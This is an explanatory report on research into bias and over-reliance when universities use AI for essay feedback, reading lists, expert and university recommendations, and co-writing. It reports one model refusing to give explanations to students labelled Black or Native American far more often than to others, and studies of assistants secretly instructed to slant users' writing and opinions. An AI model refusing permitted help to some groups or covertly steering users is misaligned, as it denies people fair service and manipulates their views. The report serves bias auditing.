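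Human markers also gave these students above-average scores. On two of the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli tested, the models pulled marks towards the middle, which lowers the best writers' marks most. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that two older types of scoring model similarly penalised highly proficient second-language writers. A model that marks good essays too low will disadvantage any group that writes many of them, even if race and language don't affect its scores, and removing names would not fix this.

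Few audits have tested AI feedback or grading on university-level work, and most of those cover something other than student essays. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) tested academic papers and found that Gemini and Llama tended to favour male names, while GPT-4o mini and Mistral tended to favour female ones. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), assessments of computer code varied with the supposed author and with writing style. Anonymous marking would hide the author's name but not the style. For feedback on undergraduate essays, the best evidence comes from studies that used schoolchildren's work and labels that few lecturers would type into a prompt. The effects could be larger or smaller for a third-year dissertation, which is longer and more technical and has fewer spelling mistakes to comment on.

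Another limitation is that all four models Tan and colleagues tested had been superseded by late 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran provide the best evidence on newer models. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients who differed only in name. They found no significant differences in their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' weak results for names, but the audit did not test labels or style and could have missed small effects.

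*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit methods on ten leading models and found that the methods usually differed on which model was most biased, so a university should not expect one audit to identify the fairest model. The most useful audit therefore copies the university's own prompt and assignments, and someone has to repeat it whenever the model changes.

### Comparison with human teachers

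Tan and colleagues take the terms for their main findings, "positive feedback bias" and "feedback withholding bias", from research on people. They cite studies in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students and avoided substantive criticism for fear of seeming racist. Other studies they cite found lower expectations of English learners and students with learning disabilities, and different standards for girls and boys.

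The resemblance suggests that models learn these patterns from human writing, though none of the audits traced them to particular training data. Tuning may add to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score sample answers during tuning. The models often scored texts in mainstream English higher than equivalent texts in African American Language, and their scores matched human preferences less well for the African American Language texts.

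It is not known whether the models are more biased than teachers. The education blogger Joanne Jacobs doubts that they are, but these audits cannot settle the question because nobody gave teachers the same essays with the same labels. Education Week contrasts teachers, who can ignore an irrelevant detail such as a Spanish-sounding name, with models, which treat everything in the prompt as relevant. This seems too generous to teachers, because the research on withheld criticism suggests that they often don't ignore the name, and names alone have only a weak effect on models.

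A more important difference is that one model can serve a whole university. A student taught by a dozen lecturers meets different prejudices, some of which may cancel out. If every module uses the same tool, the student meets the same bias each time, especially if busy lecturers pass on its comments unedited. However, a model is easier to test for bias. A department can run it on 600 essays in a day, and can give it the same essay 20 times under different names, which a lecturer would notice.

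### When adapting feedback is good teaching

Some of the differences in these audits are acceptable. Good teachers adapt their comments to the student, and Tan and colleagues accept that this may be better than ignoring a student's characteristics. A second-language writer may want every article and preposition corrected. A student with dyslexia may find short, direct comments easier to use, and one who has lost interest may need encouragement before criticism. Many educators also argue that students are more engaged when teachers acknowledge their cultures. A tool that gave everyone identical feedback would pass a counterfactual audit but serve some of these students badly.

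The argument against giving the model a label such as "English learner" is that the essay is better evidence of what this student can do than a description of a group. The model can comment on article errors without knowing the writer's first language, and if the essay has none, the label can only add corrections that the writer doesn't need. Extra praise doesn't help the student either if it replaces useful criticism.

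The disagreement is partly about whether a label gives a teacher useful information that isn't in the essay. A recorded learning disability can, because two students may make the same mistake for different reasons and need different explanations. Knowing a student's race doesn't help a teacher explain how to fix a paragraph, so shifts caused by a race label are very hard to defend. Language background falls in between, because it can help a tool explain why an error occurs (Japanese has no articles, for instance) but does not justify saying less about the argument.

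It also matters whether the adapted feedback adds comments on language or replaces comments on argument with them. Suppose an unlabelled essay gets four comments on argument and two on language. If the "English learner" version gets four on argument and five on language, the student loses only some reading time. If it gets one on argument and five on language, the student loses most of the advice that would improve the essay's reasoning. Tan and colleagues' word lists look more like the second case, since "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" all became less common. But they only counted words, so a university would need to count comments to be sure.

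A tool could ask students what kind of help they want instead of inferring it from their records. But students who lack confidence may ask only for easy corrections. A sensible compromise is to let students choose the tone and the amount of language help, but to give everyone comments on the argument.

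## Checking generated study material, references and advice for bias

An audit of feedback has an obvious comparison, because the same essay should get equally useful comments whatever name is on it. Students also ask AI to explain topics, suggest reading, name experts and recommend universities, and many of these requests have no obvious match. If a chatbot names ten physicists and two of them are women, nobody can call the list biased or fair without deciding how many women a fair list would contain. Auditors can choose between several standards, all with weaknesses:

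| Output | Possible standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | The same request for a student with a different background | Counts useful adaptation as bias |
| Stories and pictures | Population or workforce figures | Accepts existing inequality as fair |
| References | The papers that human authors cited | Researchers' own citing habits are biased |
| Experts | All researchers in the field, or equal shares for each group | Ignores how well each person suits the request |
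| University advice | A world list of universities, or the same request from a different student | Leaves out fees, visas and entry requirements |

### One list of ten authors

Suppose a student asks for ten physicists to read, and the chatbot names eight men and two women. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, use two measures that give very different impressions of such a list. Both run from 0 to 1. *Diversity* is highest when every group has an equal share:

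diversity = −(sum of each share × its logarithm) ÷ logarithm of the number of groups

*Parity* is highest when the shares match those in a reference population:

parity = 1 − half the sum of the gaps between list shares and population shares

The list's diversity is −(0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8) ÷ ln 2, or 0.72. Its parity depends on the population it is compared with. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit with the same main title, gives the share of women among authors in American Physical Society journals. The share is 14% in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, and 32% in physics education research.

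| Standard | Women expected among ten | Parity | The list has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter authors | 1.4 | 0.94 | Slightly more women than expected |
| Physics education authors | 3.2 | 0.88 | About one woman too few |
| Equal shares | 5 | 0.70 | Three women too few |

The list therefore looks fair when compared with the authors working in condensed matter physics, but clearly biased when compared with an equal split. The right standard depends on what the list is for. A student who wants to know who works in the field needs a list that reflects its actual gender balance, but a lecturer choosing speakers for a careers event may have good reason to want equal numbers of men and women. The two standards can conflict, since a list of five men and five women would have a perfect diversity score, but its parity with condensed matter authors would fall to 0.64.

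Ten names are too few to show whether a model is biased, because a random draw of ten physics education authors would include two women or fewer about a third of the time. Repeating the request provides less evidence than the number of names suggests, since models often return the same people. Auditors learn more by varying the subfield and the wording.

### Explanations fitted to the student

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested how nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, adapt teaching content to a student's stated background. The prompts used 27 labels for race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. In one task, the model chose between ready-made explanations of a topic at three or five levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote explanations of 207 topics, and the researchers used three readability formulas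 to estimate the US school grade each explanation would suit. The formulas seem to work at least roughly, since explanations for "a child" scored at about grade 7 and those for "a college student" at about grade 13.

The comparison standard was the average for related labels, so the researchers compared "low-income" with the other income labels:

score = (average level for the label − average for related labels) ÷ standard deviation across related labels

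*Mean absolute bias* is the average size of these scores, ignoring plus and minus signs, and *maximum difference bias* is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For the three main models, mean absolute bias was highest for income, maximum difference bias was highest for income and disability, and both were lowest for sex and race. The differences between labels were statistically significant in nearly every comparison.

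The direction of these differences was less consistent. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for disabled students than for able-bodied students, but wrote easier explanations for them. Weissburg and colleagues count both as harmful because students learn best from material at the right level. That is reasonable, but the average difficulty across labels is not necessarily the right level for any student.

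The published formula also cancels out the size of the gap between groups, which is a serious problem. A model that writes at grades 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 for three income groups, a difference no student would notice, gets scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A model that writes at grades 7, 10 and 13 gets the same scores. If the researchers used the formula as published, their results show that models treat the labels differently, but not that income matters more than race.

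Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation in more than 90% of cases for students labelled "black" or "native american", but in fewer than 20% for any other label. This is the clearest inequality, but the bias scores don't reflect it because the researchers removed refusals before calculating them. A student who gets no explanation is surely worse off than one who gets an easy one, so an audit should report refusals for each group. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

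### Stories, examples and pictures

Two explanations at the same reading level can still differ in the examples they use. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student through children swapping apples and oranges, and to a high-income student through international business and investment. Its explanation of border security for a Hispanic student mentioned possible "personal or cultural connections" to the topic, but its explanations for students of other races or ethnicities did not. The models also often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the request was in English. Weissburg and colleagues selected these examples and do not report how common such examples were. A department could measure this by having two people count them without seeing the student labels.

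Some biases are visible only across many outputs. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) describes a test in which Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a character's name 100 times for each of several jobs, and every software developer was called Marcus Chen. A single case study about Marcus Chen is not biased, but a lecturer who generates twenty for a programming course might get twenty male developers, which would misrepresent almost any workforce. Requests for whole case studies may produce more variety than requests for a name, so the lecturer should test the kind of prompt the course uses.

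Most of the evidence on bias in generated stories and pictures comes from outside teaching. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which generated stories and travel tips mentioned poorer countries less often, and more negatively, than richer ones. It also cites a 2023 study of "US bias" in image generators. Developers have since replaced those generators, so a university that wants pictures for its slides has to test the tool it uses.

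A check for bias also needs a standard to compare the output against. Suppose 20% of a country's engineers and 35% of a department's engineering students are women, and women appear in 20% of the generated pictures of engineers used in lectures. The pictures match the share of women in the profession but under-represent women compared with the department. If the pictures are meant to show students who belongs in engineering, the student figure is the better standard.

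### References

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models' references with those of human authors. They took 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language processing and removed sentences containing citations, one at a time. They gave six models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, the text around each gap and asked for a new sentence citing the same number of real papers. The original sentences contained about 133,000 citations.

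The models tended to choose highly cited papers, especially when the citation supported a claim. In such sentences, DeepSeek's choices had about 4.5 times as many citations as the human choices, and GPT-5.1's had about 3.6 times as many. When a sentence criticised or contrasted earlier work, the citation gap was much smaller, but the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human ones. The conference papers appeared after the models' training had ended, so the training data could not have included the latest research. This only partly explains the pattern, which remained when the researchers looked at earlier work that could have been in every model's training data.

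Human citations are a doubtful standard, though. Authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7–10% of the cases that the researchers could trace, while the models cited people that close to the authors in no more than 1.6%. This departs from human practice, but it may give a student, who has no co-authors to favour, a broader reading list. The age gap also matters more in language processing, where methods change every year, than it would in medieval history.

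Other audits agree only partly. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models also favoured highly cited papers, but preferred more recent ones. Algaba and colleagues had the models generate reference lists instead of filling gaps in sentences, which may explain the difference. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) rejects the hypothesis that models tend to recommend highly cited papers. It tested three models, including ChatGPT, and found that the mix of men and women among the recommended authors was almost identical to the real one. The recommendations were therefore fair by the population standard, although most recommended authors were still men. The share of authors from developing countries was slightly, but not significantly, higher than in reality. Models probably favour famous papers in many situations, but whether they prefer old, new or Western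 work seems to depend on the task.

An auditor can avoid relying on human citations. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) uses a counterfactual audit in which the prompt contains all the candidate papers and only the authority signals change. A university library could run a similar test by giving a chatbot five abstracts and swapping the journal names.

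Invented references need a separate count because they are errors. In Liu and colleagues' study, a bibliographic database contained 86.7% of the human references, 39.5% of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 81.9% of those from DeepSeek. If real references were equally easy to find for humans and models, about 46% of Claude's (39.5 ÷ 86.7) and 94% of DeepSeek's would be real. The rest would be invented or too garbled to trace. The researchers left untraceable references out of the bias analysis. If models invent more references when they need an obscure paper, this would leave mostly famous papers and could have distorted the results. But the main patterns held when the researchers used only the gaps for which all six models had supplied traceable papers.

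Models can still make more errors about some fields than others. Barolo and colleagues found that models answered more accurately about condensed matter physics, which had about 86,000 authors in the study's data, than about physics education, which had about 1,000. One model, Gemma 2 9B, gave the same paper identifier for every physics education author it named, and the paper did not exist. Students in small fields may therefore have to check more of the answers they receive.

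### Whom models name as experts

From December 2024 to January 2025, Barolo and colleagues asked six open models three times a day to name physicists. Researchers based in the US made up 30% of the authors in the reference data but more than half of the recommendations in every task. The models also named too many people with White-sounding names and too few with Asian-sounding ones, as classified by software. Across all tasks, the models named men and women in proportions close to the population's, but four of the six named only men when asked for the five most influential experts.

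The reference population comes from the American Physical Society's journals, which probably attract more American authors than physics journals in general, so the bias towards the US would look even larger in a comparison with all the world's physicists. But comparing "the most influential experts" with every published author is a little unfair, since the request is for unusual people. This objection doesn't apply to the results for early-career researchers. Most of the models were worse at finding them than at finding senior researchers, even though the request specified the career stage.

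Newer models still have this problem. Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked 22 of them to list physicists in December 2025 and January 2026. When a prompt asked for a balanced list of men and women, the lists became more diverse but included fewer people whom the researchers could match to a real physicist. Giving two Gemini 2.5 models web search kept accuracy high but made the lists less diverse by gender and ethnicity, which an auditor who checked only for invented names would have missed.

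The answer also depends on the country the student gives. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, the third audit in the series, sent 928,800 requests about six disciplines to 43 models. In half of the prompts, the person asking was a PhD student seeking an advisor, and the stated country was Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. The country strongly affected how diverse the lists of researchers were, while the language of the prompt and the person's role hardly mattered. Requests from Japan produced accurate but very uniform lists of highly productive researchers, and requests from South Africa produced less accurate lists.

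A uniform list of names may be a good answer for a student in Japan, who probably wants an advisor nearby, because most academics there have Japanese names. It is much harder to defend giving a student in South Africa more names that are invented or don't fit the request.

### University and career advice

Shailya and colleagues created 360 fictional students who differed in gender, nationality and financial background. For each student, they asked three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) to recommend three master's programmes with "a good chance of acceptance". Between 52% and 80% of the recommended universities were in the US or the UK. These countries have about 19% of the 1,503 universities in the QS world ranking, which the researchers used for comparison. The two countries have a larger share of the top 100, so the imbalance would look smaller if the researchers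 had used only those universities.

The models also recommended lower-ranked universities to poorer students. Converting the published reputation scores back into ranks, with unranked universities counted as 1,200th, gives these averages:

| Model | "High-class" background | "Low-class" background |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 44th | 513th |
| Llama | 116th | 249th |
| Gemma | 415th | 539th |

The students had asked about their chance of acceptance, and the basic prompt gave no grades that could justify different answers. Some difference might still be reasonable, because money limits where people can study, but Shailya and colleagues point out that many universities offer scholarships. Omitting these universities rules them out before the student can decide whether to apply.

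The findings on gender are more convincing because they include a comparison of students with the same qualifications. Even when the prompt described a strong engineering background, women and transgender students received many suggestions for social policy courses. The researchers also measured how well the recommended subjects matched the student's interests by dividing the number of subject tags they shared by the number of distinct tags across both. For Llama, the score was 0.79 for men, 0.69 for women and 0.63 for transgender students.

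The paper's measure of how accessible a university is deserves less trust. It uses the distance between the capitals of the student's and the university's countries, penalizes distance more steeply for poorer students, and ignores fees and visas. An expensive university across the border would therefore score better than a free one on another continent. The paper also describes India as "completely invisible" because it scores zero for all three models, although the paper's own table implies that Llama recommended one of the 46 Indian universities in the ranking.

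All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and are far less capable than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so these biases may be larger or smaller in those chatbots. Still, a student is unlikely to notice such a bias by asking the chatbot for its reasons. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which the user's identity significantly changed which universities the chatbot recommended, while its explanations obscured this.

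In careers advice, Shailya and colleagues cite a study of job-recommendation systems that recommended lower-paid work to some fictional applicants depending on their gender. Those systems were not general-purpose chatbots, so a careers service would need to run its own test. It could submit the same degree, marks and experience for a man and a woman, then compare the typical salaries of the suggested jobs. A direct comparison makes sense here because gender, unlike income, is not a reason to suggest a different job.

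### Language and viewpoint

The best evidence of a preference for standard English comes from grading. Jadhav and colleagues, whose test of altered essays appears in the previous section, suggest that models associate informal language with poor content because their training text is mostly formal. Qwen, which had more multilingual training than Llama, took off fewer points for style. This fits their explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways. Both models' scores also correlated only weakly with human scores (0.32 and 0.34), so they were poor graders even apart from any bias.

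Models can also slant a debate without favouring a political side. In Liu and colleagues' study, 19% of human citation sentences criticised earlier work or contrasted it with the paper's own, compared with 11–17% of the models' sentences. GPT-5.1 cited work to support a claim in 41% of sentences, compared with 21% for humans. The models replaced critical human sentences with supportive ones in 12–31% of cases, but replaced supportive sentences with critical ones in only 4–8%. Giving GPT-5.1 web search made almost no difference. Another language model classified the sentences, but three human annotators found the same trend.

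A literature review that a student has AI draft may therefore make scholars seem to agree more than they do. However, the human rate is not necessarily the right target for a student essay, because conference authors have an extra reason to criticise: they have to show that their method beats its rivals.

None of these audits tested essay answers for Western or political slant, and choosing a standard for that would be especially hard. For a question such as what caused the First World War, a department could ask historians from several countries to list the essential arguments, then count how many appear in the answers. For a political question such as rent control, it could request the case for and the case against in otherwise identical prompts, then have readers from both sides judge which is better argued. Equal quality is a sensible standard only where informed people disagree. If a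 student asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer that makes both cases equally strong is misleading, so the auditor has to decide which questions are open before looking at any output.

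## Testing whether biased output changes what people write and believe

An audit can find a slant in a model's output, but the slant does little harm if every reader rejects it. Bias is harmful mainly when combined with over-reliance. For example, an economics student might ask a chatbot for help with an essay on the minimum wage and get points that mostly favour one side. The essay suffers if the student doesn't notice the slant and builds on those points. The student's education suffers more if they go on believing the slanted view, or a mistake in the output, after the chat ends.

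Researchers have tested every link in this chain, but mostly in separate experiments and rarely with students:

| Link | Test | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| The output is slanted | Audit | None needed |
| The user doesn't notice | Ask whether the output seemed balanced | Adults recruited online |
| The user adopts it | Compare finished texts | Adults recruited online; writers in India and the US |
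| The effect outlasts the AI | Remove the AI and test again | University students, among others, but on a sorting task |

Researchers can test whether biased output changes both writing and beliefs in one experiment by randomly giving some writers an assistant that favours one side and others a neutral one. They then measure the opinions expressed in the finished texts and, separately, the opinions the writers hold. Both measures are necessary because people can paste in a sentence they don't believe, and a suggestion they never use can still persuade them. The comparison group needs a neutral assistant because, if it wrote without AI, the difference between the groups would also include the effect of help with phrasing on the argument. Asking writers for their opinions again a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

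### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 American adults, averaging 38 years old, write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, while the other two saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favor social media in one group and oppose it in the other. Another 500 people then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

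Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, the text in each assisted group moved about 0.29 points towards the assistant's side, an effect size of 0.5 standard deviations (SD = 0.58).

The assistants changed people's opinions less than half as much as they changed the text. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect on opinion was 0.22 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one. A researcher who looked only at the writing would therefore overestimate how much people had changed their minds.

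Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose assistant favored their own view, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant favored the opposing view. These figures are approximate because the researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only after the writing, when the assistant had already slightly influenced the answers.

Lazy copying explains part of the effect on the text but probably not all of it. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the suggestions. The text shifted by 0.38 points among participants who finished in under 160 seconds, and still by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But participants chose their own pace, so it is unclear whether taking longer reduced the effect or the slower writers were simply those who ignored the suggestions.

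The control group had no assistant, but the two assistants moved people in opposite directions. Help with phrasing alone could not have done that. The size of the effects is still a poor guide to how much everyday chatbots influence people. Of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested, 86% took the side the researchers had chosen, and few students will use a tool that one-sided. On the other hand, this task took about six minutes, and a student may use the same tool for years.

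Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a March 2026 follow-up by a team that included Mor Naaman, who also worked on the first experiment. More than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing in education. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. If the result for people who accepted nothing holds up, a lecturer who searches essays for AI-written text will miss some of the AI's influence.

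Neither experiment closely resembles coursework. Students who spend a week on an essay also read other sources, which may weaken the influence of the biased output. But students new to a topic may have weaker opinions about it than most adults have about social media or the death penalty, which could make them easier to sway. The effect on students could therefore be smaller or larger than in these experiments, and only an experiment in a course would show which.

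### Mistakes that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments to test whether an AI's bias persists in people's decisions after they stop using it. Participants did a simulated medical diagnosis task, some with advice from a biased AI. When those participants later worked without the advice, they made the same errors the AI had made.

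Vicente and Matute (2026) used a similar task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. In the first of three experiments, 175 university students looked at pictures of tissue samples and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, using a simple rule about which colour of cell was more common. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about 20% of the time, always in the same direction. The students then classified 25 samples alone. Those who had read beforehand how often the AI was wrong took over less of its bias than those who had read how often it was right. In the third experiment, the 165 people who had the AI's advice made more errors than the 78 who worked alone throughout, although a warning gave some protection.

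Surprisingly, people picked up these mistakes even though they had the rule and could see the colours. Students answering an essay question have no such rule. Still, 60 consecutive pieces of advice on one narrow judgement, with a consistent error, may be more intensive training than a term of ordinary chatbot use.

People can pick up an AI's bias even when they usually keep their own answers. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants completed 300 trials. In each trial, they judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in only 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed, but their own judgements became more biased.

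Both tasks have right answers, so "bias" here means a consistent error, not a prejudice or a political slant. The closest equivalent at a university is probably grading. A department could have teaching assistants grade essays with an AI that is harsh on informal language, then take the AI away and test whether they grade informal essays more harshly than colleagues who never used it.

### Whether AI makes writers sound alike

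If people all write with the same model, their writing may become more alike, and those whose style differs most from the model's have the most to lose. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the US write about topics connected to their cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles, changing both what they wrote and how they wrote it. They also improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians'.

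Contractor and Reyes found no such convergence among their American undergraduates. In the first session, access to AI raised the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated by 22.2 percentage points, but the essays were no more alike than the control group's.

The designs differ in several ways that could explain this. Agarwal and colleagues' participants received suggestions for the text they were writing. The undergraduates with access to ChatGPT had it in a separate browser tab, and 56% of them used it to explain concepts, while 29% used it to draft text. The undergraduates also wrote about technical subjects, with a shared introductory reading and set questions, so their essays would have a lot in common even without AI. An essay about a favourite festival can reflect much more of the writer's background, which leaves more for AI suggestions to remove. The undergraduates all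 attended one college, so the experiment was not designed to detect one culture's writing moving towards another's.

Similarity and slant are also different. Suppose five essays on carbon capture score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10 for optimism about the technology, and AI help raises each score by two points. The essays differ from one another as much as before, but all are more optimistic. Contractor and Reyes's finding is therefore evidence against uniformity in that setting, but it doesn't rule out a shared slant. A university worried about both has to measure both the spread of the essays and their average position.

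### What staff change before they send feedback

Lecturers and teaching assistants could correct slanted AI feedback before students see it. But Du and colleagues, whose audit found gender differences in AI feedback, warn that teachers have a "documented tendency" to forward such feedback with minimal adjustments. They cite *Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), a controlled experiment with 65 university instructors. Its abstract reports that the AI helped instructors give detailed, personalised feedback in less time, but gives no figure for how often they forwarded the AI's feedback unchanged.

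In a later study, *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,349 AI-generated drafts from a feedback platform and found that teachers sent 77.8% of them unchanged. The 117 teachers worked in schools and universities, and the drafts were comments on short answers in subjects such as chemistry and computer science. The paper's discussion section states that more than half of the teachers never edited a draft, but the paper also reports that 60 of the 117, just over half, did so at least once. Four of the five researchers also worked on the 2025 experiment, and the dataset includes data from earlier studies of the platform, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

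Sending a draft unchanged is not necessarily careless, because these drafts averaged only 43 words and the teacher had already marked the answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect before the model wrote the draft. Editing habits also varied widely. Half of the teachers changed fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the most active tenth changed about two-thirds or more.

University teaching assistants seemed more selective about using AI suggestions, but they rarely edited the text they inserted. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied 11 assistants who commented on economics essays in an American course with 354 students. Every comment box stayed empty until the assistant inserted an AI suggestion, inserted an older comment supplied by the instructors, or wrote something new. The assistants used AI suggestions for 51.3% of their 6,121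 comments. After 4,489 insertions of either kind, they edited 806 comments, leaving about 82% unchanged, which is close to the figure from the feedback platform.

The assistants also corrected 11.3% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met a criterion. An expert who checked 60 of the course's essays found that the same kind of AI judgement was wrong 15.4% of the time. The two samples differ, but the comparison suggests that the assistants missed some mistakes.

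Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, reach the more reassuring conclusion that assistants adapted the AI's drafts instead of copying them. They studied 11 assistants on a machine-learning course where feedback was optional. The assistants used the AI's draft in 54% of the cases in which they gave feedback, and the overlap between draft and final text averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average isn't enough to establish that they adapted the drafts, because it includes comments they wrote without using the draft. If they had copied every draft they used, and their other comments had an overlap of 0.13, the average would also have been about 0.60. In interviews, though, several assistants described cutting and rewording drafts, so they adapted at least some of them.

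The drafts also raised the share of submissions that received any feedback by 10.8 percentage points. This helps students if the drafts are fair, but if the drafts are slanted, more students receive slanted comments.

Light editing also occurs outside feedback on assignments. In *Oversight in Action* (2024), an instructor reviewed AI answers to questions on a course forum. More than half of the 95 answers the instructor adopted needed fewer than ten edits, and most edits removed text.

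None of these researchers deliberately added bias to the drafts, so their figures measure how much staff edit, not whether they would catch bias. Many of the edits shortened a comment or made it more specific, which can easily leave its tone unchanged. A direct test would give staff drafts for the same essays, generated with and without a label such as "English learner", and check whether the differences between the drafts remained in the comments staff sent.

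### Multiplying slant by acceptance

A university could estimate the combined effect in the same way as for factual errors, by multiplying how often output is slanted by how often people let the slant through. In an invented case, 20% of outputs carry a slant and users let 85% of those through:

0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17

So 17% of finished texts carry the slant. This assumes that each text draws on one output, that users either keep a slant in full or remove it completely, and that they add none of their own. If an essay instead draws on five outputs, each with an independent 17% chance of contributing a slant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%.

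Averages can also hide unequal effects. Suppose half of the students get slanted output 30% of the time and leave 95% of it in their texts, while the other half get it 10% of the time and leave in 75%. The averages are still 20% and 85%, but 28.5% of the first group's texts are slanted, compared with 7.5% of the second group's. Second-language writers could plausibly be in the first group, since non-native speakers were less likely to report the chatbot's errors in Li and colleagues' statistics course.

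The 85% in the example is the share of factual errors that learners on that course failed to report, and there is little reason to expect the same rate for bias. A learner can check a formula against a textbook, but no textbook lists how many objections an essay on rent control should contain. A slanted answer may also be true in every sentence and biased only in what it omits. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance is harder to detect in areas without clear benchmarks for a correct answer. This suggests that people would miss bias more often than factual errors. But people also resist opinions they dislike. Jakesch and colleagues' participants accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant disagreed with them, so the rate probably depends on the reader.

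Without an answer key, researchers can't count the slanted texts one by one. They can compare averages instead:

share of slant passed on = gap between finished texts ÷ gap between outputs

If suggestions from two assistants differ by 2 points on a five-point scale of support for rent control, and the essays written with them differ by 0.8 points, then 40% of the difference carried over into the essays. Raters have to apply the scale consistently, but nobody has to decide which score is neutral.

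## Measures tested against over-reliance and bias

The amount of bad output in finished work depends on how much the model produces and how much of that people accept. A university has little control over what the model produces unless it chooses or configures the tool, so most measures are meant to reduce how much bad output people accept. They change how the chatbot answers, train students, redesign the course or add a human check. Only some of them address students skipping effort, which would be a problem even if every answer were right.

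### Shorter and less confident answers

After finding that learners missed most of a statistics chatbot's errors, Li and colleagues tested two redesigns in a quasi-experiment. Learners whose chatbot gave shorter answers were better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies, but they did not consult other resources more. Learners whose chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

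The mixed result makes sense because a chatbot that hedges every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and constant hedging lowers a learner's acceptance from 95% to 75% for right and wrong answers alike. The learner then rejects two more wrong answers, but also 18 more right ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

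Hedging only the doubtful answers would be better, if the model can identify them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on incorrect answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. It also describes a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

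The most relevant test with undergraduates, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), tried a simple reminder with 199 students on a database course in Canada. The students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with a GPT-4 tutor. For about half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a warning to check its accuracy. The tutor often handled this question badly, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising. Their confidence still rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. The average loss was 0.05 marks with the warning and 0.14 without it.

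That difference is about 0.27 SD, with a p-value of 0.06, so it could be due to chance. Detecting an effect of this size reliably takes about 220 students per group, and this experiment had about 100. It also can't show whether the warning would have discouraged students from following good advice, because they received so little good advice on that question. Still, the warning takes almost no effort to add, and Bo and colleagues recommend it while cautioning that its effect may wear off.

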